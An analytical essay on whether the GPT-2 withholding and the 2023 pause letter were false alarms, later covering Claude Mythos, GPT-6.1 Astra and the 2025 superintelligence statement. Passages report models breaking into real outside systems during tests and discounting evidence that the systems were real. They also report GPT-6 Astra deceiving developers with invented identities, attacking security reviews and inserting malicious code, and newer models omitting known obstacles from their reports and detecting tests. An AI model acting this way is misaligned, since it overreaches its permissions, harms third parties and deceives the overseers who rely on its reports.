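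The letter's last question was whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models access to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. These incidents fall far short of a civilization losing control. They do support the Institute's narrower claim that developers cannot reliably control their models, although the Institute was describing the models of 2023.

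### Clark's verdict on GPT-2

Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic. Five years after the GPT-2 decision, Clark (2024) concluded in *Import AI 375* that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". The harms he and his colleagues had seen as imminent and significant turned out to be further away and, as far as he could tell in 2024, less significant.

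Clark thought OpenAI had got the timing wrong partly because it had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Very few organizations, even intelligence agencies, have that much skill and money. Misuse became common only when companies offered language models through interfaces as simple as ChatGPT's. OpenAI had also failed to foresee that people would fill the internet with low-grade text to make money, which Clark considered probably the most disruptive use so far. And it had run too few experiments. It had tested whether readers believed machine-written news, but had run no experiment to support its warning that people would "impersonate others online".

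His account is the clearest evidence that people at OpenAI expected misuse soon, though they did not say so in the announcement. He was recalling this five years later, but his account fits what OpenAI admitted in November 2019 about low-skilled abusers. The claim that the harms were less significant now looks weaker, given the two operations of October 2026 and the Russian phishing campaign.

Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can foresee what others will eventually do with it, but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He called this "a big problem" when they use imagined risks to justify present policy. His conclusion seems slightly too pessimistic, because people can sensibly take an easy precaution against a danger they can't date. But it is a strong objection to a precaution that lasts only a few months, which helps only if the danger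 would have arrived in those months or if people use the time to make something that lasts. OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 in November 2019, nearly four years before DCWeekly began using AI.

### How much credit a late harm earns

The rule used earlier for nine quiet months also works when the harm does arrive. Suppose that in February 2019 a worried person and a relaxed one both considered the statement "Some day a government will use a language model for propaganda." The worried one might have given it 99%. The relaxed one might have given it 95%, since governments try most new media sooner or later. When it happens, an onlooker who began with even odds between them now believes the worried one with a probability of

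0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

Belief has moved from 50% to 51%, so the event was almost worthless as evidence.

Now add a deadline of February 2021, the end of the "one or two years" that Clark had given the technology to mature. Suppose the worried person gives the dated statement 60% and the relaxed one 10%. A documented case before the deadline would have raised belief in the worried view to about 86%. Without one, it falls to

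0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 0.31.

DCWeekly adopted AI in September 2023. This appears to vindicate a warning that gave no date, but it would have counted against one with a deadline 31 months earlier.

Besides giving no minimum size, OpenAI's list covered "other applications we can't yet anticipate", which could include almost any misuse. Anthropic found that extortion gangs had used Claude to break into companies and steal customers' data, which was not on the list but does not contradict it. The list would clearly have been wrong only if nobody had ever misused a language model, and hardly anyone expected that.

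Jeremy Howard deserves slightly more credit because he was more specific. He thought a foreign government was the most likely abuser, and DCWeekly was part of a Russian operation aimed at American readers. But he was writing about GPT-2 and expected disinformation at massive scale. Richard Socher's remark that nobody needs AI to create fake news was also reasonably accurate. Propagandists adopted AI, but the most successful operations still relied on old methods.

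### Dates and sizes that would have settled it

The prediction of each harm could have been judged right or wrong if it had included a date and a size. The predictions below add both and are invented. The first four are based on OpenAI's list and the last two on the pause letter.

| Harm | A version that could have failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | By February 2021, a state-backed campaign publishes 1,000 machine-written articles. | Miss. DCWeekly published far more than that, but in late 2023. |
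| Impersonation | By February 2021, a machine-written message in a real person's name forces an official denial. | Miss, as far as anyone knows. The nearest cases came in 2026 and involved sound recordings. |
| Spam | By February 2021, one campaign posts 10,000 machine-written comments on a large platform. | Probably a miss, but detectors were too weak for anyone to be sure. |
| Phishing | By February 2021, attackers use machine-written messages to steal mail from five organizations. | Miss, as far as anyone knows. A Russian group did this to at least eight by August 2026. |
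| Jobs | By September 2026, call center headcount is 20% below its peak while other office work grows. | Miss, at 5.3%. |
| Loss of control | By September 2026, a developer tries for a week to shut down one of its own models and fails. | No known case. The break-ins during tests were much milder. |

These results don't prove OpenAI or the Institute wrong, because neither ever agreed to the tests, and anyone choosing a threshold in 2026 already knows whether the facts meet it. With a 5% threshold, the jobs forecast would have been a hit or close to one, depending on how other office work had done worldwide. With a deadline of 2029, the propaganda and phishing forecasts would already be hits.

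### Whether withholding GPT-2 helped

OpenAI could have been wrong to withhold GPT-2 even if every forecast in the table had come true. DCWeekly's use of GPT-3 shows that GPT-3 was useful to propagandists. The 2019 delay could have directly protected people from propagandists only if GPT-2 was useful to them too, and the little evidence there is suggests it was not. When DCWeekly took its later form in June 2021, the full GPT-2 had been free to download for a year and a half, but DCWeekly's operators went on copying and pasting for another two years. They turned out to want a model that could follow instructions such as "rewrite this article in a cynical tone", and GPT-2, which was built to continue a text, was poor at that.

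The delay could have helped indirectly, by getting developers used to restricting access. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so it can see what people ask it to do. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives used the chatbot to prepare updates for their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia. If they had run a downloaded model, OpenAI would not have seen their requests. But this is a reason to keep later models on the developer's computers, which OpenAI might have done anyway because it can charge for access. OpenAI also made the models easy to use, which Clark blamed for much of the misuse.

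Clark himself suspected that the delay had backfired by driving more groups to build their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong. He may be right, but if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February 2019, anyone could have had it that day without building anything. He also thought training costs were falling so fast that even a completely successful attempt to withhold GPT-2 could not have lasted.

The same reasoning applies to the pause letter. The pause would not have affected DCWeekly's switch to AI, because the site was using GPT-3, a weaker model than GPT-4. The switch might seem to support the Institute's warning because it came two days before the end of the six months after the letter's publication. Only safety rules that outlasted the pause could have affected the call center jobs and the break-ins of 2026.

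## How critics came to count both as false alarms

Many people remember the withholding of GPT-2 and the pause letter as failed forecasts, although OpenAI made no firm prediction of harm and the Institute made only one, without a date. Headline writers first presented OpenAI's decision as a statement that GPT-2 was dangerous. Readers then made their own assumptions about how bad the harm would be and when it would arrive, which OpenAI and the Institute had not specified. Critics compared these stronger claims with the lack of apparent harm that followed, and finally grouped the cases as a pattern of false alarms.

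### "Too dangerous to release"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it was holding back the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The Hustle, a business newsletter, headlined its report *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release*. OpenAI had not called the model "too dangerous" anywhere in its post, and had written that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Wired called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and a Guardian writer told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse". According to an essay on Zeus News, nearly every news site soon ran a version of the story paraphrased from the outlets that broke it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called a headline of this kind "overwrought".

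OpenAI helped cause this. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* explains that the company briefed selected journalists under embargo, so many stories appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. The Next Web thought that most of the articles were quite deep but that the public had probably read only the headlines.

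Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The joke is an effective objection to the view that the mere ability to do harm is reason enough to withhold something. The objection applied to OpenAI because it had listed things people could do with GPT-2 without saying how likely they were.

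The headline's wording was later quoted as if it were OpenAI's own. In 2026 The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported that OpenAI had "declared" GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", with quotation marks around words that OpenAI had not used in its announcement.

Something similar happened to the pause letter, less noticeably. The Institute had written that AI systems "can pose profound risks". Six months later, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) said the signatories had warned of profound risks as the consequence of "plowing ahead without taking a breather". This wording turned a warning about what a technology can do into a forecast of what would happen if nobody paused.

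### How bad, and how soon

Some of OpenAI's defenders were more specific about the harm than OpenAI was. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that Reddit "would be basically flooded with fake-but-realistic biased posting" if anyone published a complete text generator. He worried mainly about astroturfing (faking grassroots support for a cause), because a language model could write any number of different messages cheaply.

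Zelikman thought GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet", but could make it a much worse place. Nobody reported such a flood on Reddit after November 2019, so if he meant GPT-2, his forecast probably failed. A critic who attributes that forecast to OpenAI is mistaken. His prediction that a copy of the model would probably be online within a few months was more accurate. The Brown students published theirs after six months.

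He was replying to Hugh Zhang, an editor at the same magazine, who had argued the opposite in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Governments have to restrict nuclear weapons because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could convincingly erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop has done much less damage, in Zhang's view, because everyone has heard of it. He expected people to become similarly skeptical of text.

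Zhang also wrote that none of the samples OpenAI had shown were good enough for a malicious person to use directly. Anyone could test whether GPT-2's writing was that poor. He may have been right about the raw samples, but Max Weiss's Medicaid experiment suggests that Zhang underestimated what a propagandist could do by training even the smallest version further and discarding its worst output.

### Comparing the quiet with the wrong claim

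When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, the Independent's headline was *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world*. Readers who knew the story only from headlines could conclude either that OpenAI had released something dangerous or that GPT-2 had never been dangerous. When nothing terrible happened, the second conclusion looked right. OpenAI's actual position, that it had been unsure in February and had since learned a little, was harder to fit into a headline.

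In October 2023 Gizmodo judged the pause letter more fairly, as a request that the companies had ignored, and listed the advances they had made since. The comparison with a catastrophe that had not happened came later. In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist moderating a discussion among AI experts at the paper's DealBook Summit, said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

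An uneventful release would disprove an advocate's prediction that the next model would end the world, but by the earlier arithmetic it would barely count against a 1% estimate. Still, Roose was describing how people had begun to react, and he could be right about that even if their reasoning is wrong.

### OpenAI changes its account of GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI appeared to accept part of the criticism. *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. People who expect a leap can only practice for it, which OpenAI said meant treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it gave GPT-2 as the example. It now expected steady progress, and thought the best way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from how people used it, an approach it called iterative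 deployment.

An earlier version of the post was blunter. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz copied a passage in which OpenAI called its caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI later changed this to "outsized", which is milder because outsized caution can still be sensible. It also changed "didn't release the model" to "initially didn't release". Both changes make the post slightly kinder to the people who made the decision in 2019. OpenAI had replaced "disproportionate" by 7 March, when Nolan (2025) quoted the newer wording in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

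Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, had worked on the GPT-2 release. He praised most of the post but objected to its account of GPT-2. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time. He also wrote that no part of the decision had rested on the idea that AGI would come suddenly.

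He was more worried about the future. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" from people who raised concerns, and that without it the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Brundage has the better case on the history. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was withholding the model because people might misuse it, and a staged release is hard to distinguish from iterative deployment. But OpenAI also called the decision an experiment and hoped it would help establish norms for later research, so the staged release was partly a rehearsal. It makes little sense to judge a rehearsal by whether the model did any harm, though people can still complain that the release took nine months.

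Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment, with precautions, but thought OpenAI had drawn the wrong lesson from GPT-2. Critics in 2019 had wanted the full model published at once, when nobody understood what effect it might have. He wrote that the effect turned out to be "nothing" and that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight." On his view, caution that proves unnecessary may still have been right at the time, and denying this is outcome bias. He overstated OpenAI's control when he wrote that it could still "turn the damn thing off", because it had kept control only of the versions it had not yet published.

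Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI would always do this. The same doubt applies to the crying-wolf charge, because a harmless release is good evidence about the next model only if the two are similar. GPT-2's harmlessness was therefore little reason to feel reassured about GPT-4.

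### Joining the cases into a pattern

In 2023, Grady and Castro were already treating the pause letter as part of a recurring "Tech Panic Cycle" in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They described four stages. At first, few people know about a new technology and most of them trust it. Then activists, threatened industries, politicians and the press spread alarm. The alarm fades as the public gets used to the technology, and finally people laugh at the old fears while the alarmists move on to something new. Grady and Castro placed AI in the second stage, called the letter's signatories "alarmists", and wanted governments to put off new laws aimed at generative AI until the last stage.

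Grady and Castro chose printed books, recorded sound and film, three technologies that most people now regard as harmless. In their examples, nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and murders, and in 1927 a physician at Heidelberg connected jazz with tooth decay. If they had chosen asbestos, leaded gasoline and tobacco, they would have found that the early warnings were correct and that governments acted far too late.

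A real danger also looks like a panic in the second stage, when alarm is spreading and nobody yet knows who is right. A government can safely wait for the alarm to fade if there is no danger, but if the danger is real, the harm will come while the government is still waiting. Grady and Castro partly concede this when they write that a fear that never came true may have been about a real risk, because people often adapt in time. They also made an undated forecast of their own, that the comparison between AI and nuclear war would not prove valid, "at least not anytime soon".

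Their account leaves out GPT-2, but Marcus brought it back into the argument in June 2026. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, then, about two months later, opened it to the public with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus recalled the withholding of GPT-2 in 2019 and noted that Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, had helped write OpenAI's post about that model. He thought they had been using the same "scare, hype, release" strategy for seven years.

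The writer was Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter and whom Grady and Castro had named among the alarmists. His post contains all four steps. He calls OpenAI's announcement the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post". He observes that after two months "the world has not ended", giving the warning a severity and a date. He then treats the lack of disaster as proof that there was nothing to fear, and goes on to join the two cases.

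But the later release was roughly what Anthropic had said it would do. When Mythos was announced, The Decoder reported that the company planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model and then make Mythos-class models widely available. Anthropic had not predicted that the world would end within two months. Marcus could reasonably ask whether two months was long enough for the safeguards to be effective, but he would then be criticizing Anthropic for too little caution.

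The Decoder compared the same two cases and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. GPT-2 had produced "passable text at best", while Mythos had found flaws that had survived decades of human review, including one 27 years old. Companies can make similar announcements based on very different evidence, which a critic who looks only at the announcements will miss.

### The critics' best case

The critics do have serious arguments, and none of them depends on misquoting anyone.

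The Institute's call for labs to pause "immediately" committed it to the view that waiting would make things worse. If dangerous AI had been twenty years away, the labs could have kept training for a while and paused later, when people knew more about the systems they were trying to make safe. The Institute could coherently reply that the last good time to prepare was near, even if the danger was not, just as a town has to start building a flood wall years before the flood. But it then needed to explain what labs and auditors could achieve in the summer of 2023 that they could not have achieved a year later, and it offered little explanation beyond the speed of the race.

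Vague wording also lets authors take credit and escape blame. OpenAI can say it foresaw the problem if someone uses a language model for fraud, and that it only imagined the possibility if nobody does. This is the most damaging argument because authors have already been able to take the credit. In 2024, Clark could truthfully report that every misuse on the list had occurred. The authors could benefit from the vague wording even if they never intended to.

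Delay has drawbacks too. Zhang thought AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's published work within days, and that if OpenAI stopped publishing, others might follow. Outsiders also couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. This was a good suggestion because anyone could have checked whether OpenAI kept to the date. With a government moratorium, the harm could last longer. In a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark himself called policy "a ratchet", because governments rarely give back powers they acquire. He now prefers a few ideas that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one risk.

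The last argument is that AI companies profit from alarm. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that by August 2019 some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI intern who trusted the people he knew there, still took the second view seriously in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He pointed out that OpenAI was then a nonprofit that could expect more donations if it got more attention, and that it had invited the press coverage. He said outsiders couldn't know that it wasn't mainly after money and influence. Even Zelikman, who supported OpenAI, titled one part of his article "Legislation Needs Hype" and argued that refusing to release a model at all had more emotional force than promising to wait for better laws.

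OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate, but the way to test its warning is to check whether the harms it warned about occurred. Lowe made much the same point when he wrote that the issues deserved attention even if OpenAI was driven by greed. The charge of self-interest applies less well to the Institute, which had no model to sell, though Grady and Castro observed that Elon Musk founded a rival AI lab within a month of signing and might have wanted to slow the competition.

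The publicity theory can also become impossible to refute. When OpenAI played down its GPT-2 caution in March 2025, Marcus told Nolan that the post was "a way to hype AGI". Fifteen months later he described Anthropic's caution as hype. He may have been right both times, because companies can advertise in more than one way. But if withholding a model and later regretting it both count as hype, nothing a company does could count against the theory, which was Popper's complaint about psychoanalysis.

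### A search for one failed prediction

In December 2024 a writer who shares the safety advocates' fears looked for evidence to support the crying-wolf charge. The writer checked several published versions of the charge, including an opinion piece in Forbes. None cited a specific prediction that had failed, and some treated calls for regulation as predictions. The writer then asked Twitter users for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false.

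Nobody sent one that met this standard. Several people mentioned GPT-2, but OpenAI's concern about that model had been misinformation and similar misuse. The awkward cases included a 2023 recommendation by The Future Society, a nonprofit, for strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations, because they might threaten human existence if something went seriously wrong. Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above that limit, for anyone to download. Someone else reported that StopAI, a protest group, had once warned of extinction from models of that size and later removed the claim from its website, though the writer couldn't confirm this.

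The writer counted the Future Society's limit as a mistake but not as a failed prediction. That is correct but a little generous, because anyone who recommends strict controls on models above some size must think those models are dangerous enough to justify the controls. Years of harmless use count against that belief, so the limit may have been an unjustified precaution.

A search like this can't show that no failed predictions exist. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly agreed with the writer. The search also missed a published candidate. Grady and Castro had written that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, once predicted that superhuman AI would end humanity by 2021. If they reported him accurately, he named an event and a date, and the prediction failed. But the prediction doesn't appear in OpenAI's post or the pause letter, so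 its failure counts only against Yudkowsky's record.

Only a specific prediction can fail this test, so a movement that issued only vague warnings would pass. Finding no failed predictions therefore clears the advocates of raising false alarms, but it gives some support to the other charge, that they avoid saying anything checkable. The writer seems to have recognized this and offered a deadline: if no AI capable of taking power from humanity has appeared within ten years, by the end of 2034, critics may fairly say that the safety movement cried wolf.

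### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Environmental regulators have had this argument for much longer. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had regulated as a precaution and later evidence showed the regulation was unnecessary. Of the 88 cases they collected that people had called false alarms, only four met both conditions. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled whether it was, or no government had acted on the alarm. Some were trade-offs, in which reducing one risk had increased another.

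One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic it expected that winter. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine can't explain why, because most Americans never received it. Some people developed a paralyzing nerve disorder after being vaccinated. The other three were saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease.

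Hansen and Tickner started from accusations, so their figure of one in 22 shows how often the accusers were right, not how often precautions are needless. It omits needless rules that nobody complained about. Hansen and Tickner also sympathized with precaution, and "not settled" is a convenient category for anyone who does. Their two conditions are still useful because they separate what people did from what they later learned.

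People who dismiss warnings about AI often mention the Year 2000 computer bug, which shows why both conditions are needed. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, and governments spent billions. The United States and Russia worked together to keep a fault in a missile warning system from starting a war. When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people decided the warnings had been a panic.

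The Y2K bug was a real danger. Engineers could set the clock on a test machine forward and watch a program fail. Some faults survived the repairs, including one in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for Down's syndrome risk. But some of the spending may have been wasted, since countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures.

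| Case | Did anyone take the precaution? | Did later evidence show it was unnecessary? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Yes | Yes. No epidemic came, although most people were unvaccinated. | Real false alarm |
| Year 2000 bug | Yes | No for the repairs in general, perhaps for some of them | Largely averted harm |
| GPT-2 | Yes, for nine months, though by a company and not a government | Partly. Nobody traced a large harm to the full model after its release. | Not settled, leaning towards a false alarm |
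| Pause letter | No | Nobody could find out, because nobody paused. | Alarm that nobody acted on |

As in the swine flu case, the precaution with GPT-2 ended and, as far as anyone knows, the feared harm did not follow. But doctors would certainly have noticed an influenza epidemic, whereas people could have misused GPT-2 undetected. The full release was also a weak test. The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the delay prevented little.

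The Year 2000 argument, that things stayed quiet because people had prepared, only partly helps defenders of GPT-2's delay. It might explain some of the quiet before August 2019, while OpenAI and the groups that had copied the model were all holding back. It doesn't help defenders of the pause letter, since the labs never paused. Hansen and Tickner's conditions don't show that the letter was wise either, because a demand that everyone ignores can't turn out to have been an unnecessary regulation, even if it was a bad idea.

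## Calls for caution that say what would prove them wrong

OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute could have made their warnings testable without being any less cautious. Three later calls for caution were partly testable. In October 2025, the Institute asked for a ban on superintelligence and named the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic restricted a model in April 2026 because of what its researchers found in tests, and OpenAI cancelled a release that September because of poor test results.

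### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners. One of the main reasons for the restriction, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was the model's skill at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to crash or take over a computer. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling.

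Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user asked it to. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the test. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and either reported no bug or described one and demonstrated it. A second copy of the model then filtered out trivial reports.

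They also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. When given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 never passed the third of five levels of severity, but Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

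The best outside evidence comes from the people who maintain the software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the maintainers fixed it, and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and the video program FFmpeg fixed other flaws. They had no reason to change their code just to support Anthropic's claims. Yaabot, a technology site, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, confirmed the model's abilities in its own evaluation.

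Carlini and colleagues also reported that the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and that the model failed to write a working exploit for a flaw it had found in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands more serious flaws was harder to check, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic was paying the contractors and sent them the most severe bugs first, so the agreement rate may not hold for the other reports.

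Anthropic dealt with part of this problem in April by publishing hashes of its secret reports. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the hash, and nobody can work out the text from the hash. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August 2026. Once a report is published, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that Anthropic had written that exact report by April. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, but other researchers can use the published report to test it. The weak point is that Anthropic decides when to tell the maintainers, and so when the 135 days begin.

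Anthropic was much vaguer about harm. It wrote that the fallout "could be severe", which can't be proved wrong, and that such capabilities would spread before long. The second claim had no date, but events have supported it. In November, seven months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released two models that it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, although the two companies don't use the same measure.

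Anthropic said in April that a wider release would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it didn't say how many of those outputs they must block. It released the model publicly about two months later. Anthropic now controls what people can do with its models more than who can use them. By October it had three tiers of access for security professionals, who could apply to use its most capable models with less blocking.

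The known harms since then are a poor test of the warning. Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests, which suggests that such skills work outside an isolated test environment. The Russian phishing operation that used Claude did real damage, but phishing mainly exploits people's trust, not the undiscovered flaws that worried Anthropic.

A better question is whether the two months helped defenders. Jeremy Howard had objected in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 would leave them unprepared. Anthropic addressed this concern by giving defenders the model first. It went to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. At the start, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. The share they had patched by the time the public got access would show how much the delay achieved. Anthropic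 promised to report within 90 days, by 6 July, on the fixes it could disclose.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

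This is a claim about a test result, and it would be false if the model had passed, whether or not any harm followed. But an outsider would need the model's scores and the pass mark to check it, and Jain's explanation included no numbers.

More is known about the tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the model before GPT-6.1, covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and deceives users about its coding. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research also evaluated GPT-6 Astra. The Institute published a report on the model's behavior in simulations on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the report found that GPT-6 Astra had invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security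 reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It did these things more often than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

So outsiders can check claims about alignment if they have access to the model. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, whereas OpenAI would have had to give testers special access to GPT-6.1.

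The next release gives a hint about OpenAI's bar for release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to its summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Jackson had described GPT-6.1 as more deceptive than earlier models. If OpenAI held back a model that was worse than GPT-6 and released two that were about equal to it, its bar may have been roughly "no worse than the last one", though outsiders shouldn't have to guess this.

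Models with equal scores may not be equally safe either. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Mowshowitz therefore thought that similar scores meant OpenAI was doing worse on safety.

Jackson expected people to call this decision hype too, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and that OpenAI called off the release the day before its developer conference. He thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because competitors under the same pressure might choose differently.

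OpenAI had also run a pause that summer with a clearer ending. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks to tighten its controls. It held back certain larger runs until new safety and security requirements were in place, and restarted one of them on 28 August. An auditor could check whether the requirements were in place that day. A pledge by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is much harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases it as a pledge that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves open who decides what is needed.

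OpenAI's warnings about hacking that August resembled its 2019 doubts about GPT-2 but were easier to resolve. OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It was unsure whether the model met a threshold in its own framework, whereas in 2019 it had been unsure whether releasing GPT-2 was right, which no test could have answered. By November it had decided that GPT-6.2 Astra did meet the threshold, which led to stricter conditions for release rather than a ban. OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

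### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), much shorter than the pause letter, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. It would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it.

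The pause letter gave a minimum of six months. The 2025 statement sets conditions instead, which makes sense when nobody can say when the danger will arrive. Conditions also let opponents know what they would have to show. But the Institute gave no percentage for either condition and did not specify which scientists count. If 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe to build, one side could call that a broad consensus and the other could point to the remaining 30%. A survey could settle the matter only if both sides had agreed beforehand on the question, the sample and the percentage required.

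The second condition measures consent, not danger. It's reasonable to want public support before anyone builds a technology that could change everyone's life, but a poll that found such support would not show that the warning was mistaken, because people might support a dangerous project.

The Institute listed concerns that range from people losing their economic role to human extinction, without giving a date or a probability for any of them. These concerns are about what would happen if superintelligence were built, so years without such harms don't count against them while companies are still trying to build it. It would be unfair to judge the Institute wrong now, but the statement also won't have a track record any time soon.

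No government has imposed the prohibition. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), an internet policy research group, replied that humans were "still around" three years after the pause letter and that US unemployment was only 4.3%. The first point rebuts a forecast that isn't in the letter. IGP's better argument was that rival governments would not trust each other enough to stop, would resist inspection, and could not force a large country to comply even if they caught it cheating. That argument also applies to the 2025 statement, because the Institute named conditions for ending the prohibition but no way to enforce it.

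### The two earlier calls, rewritten

OpenAI and the Institute could have written their calls in roughly the following form. The numbers are invented, and the authors might have defended quite different ones.

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Pause letter, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | OpenAI publishes the full model. | Labs keep training models more powerful than GPT-4. |
| **Event** | Someone uses it to fake public support with machine-written posts or comments. | Such a model causes damage, through misuse or by exceeding its instructions. |
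| **Severity** | At least 10,000 posts in one campaign | At least $1 billion in one incident |
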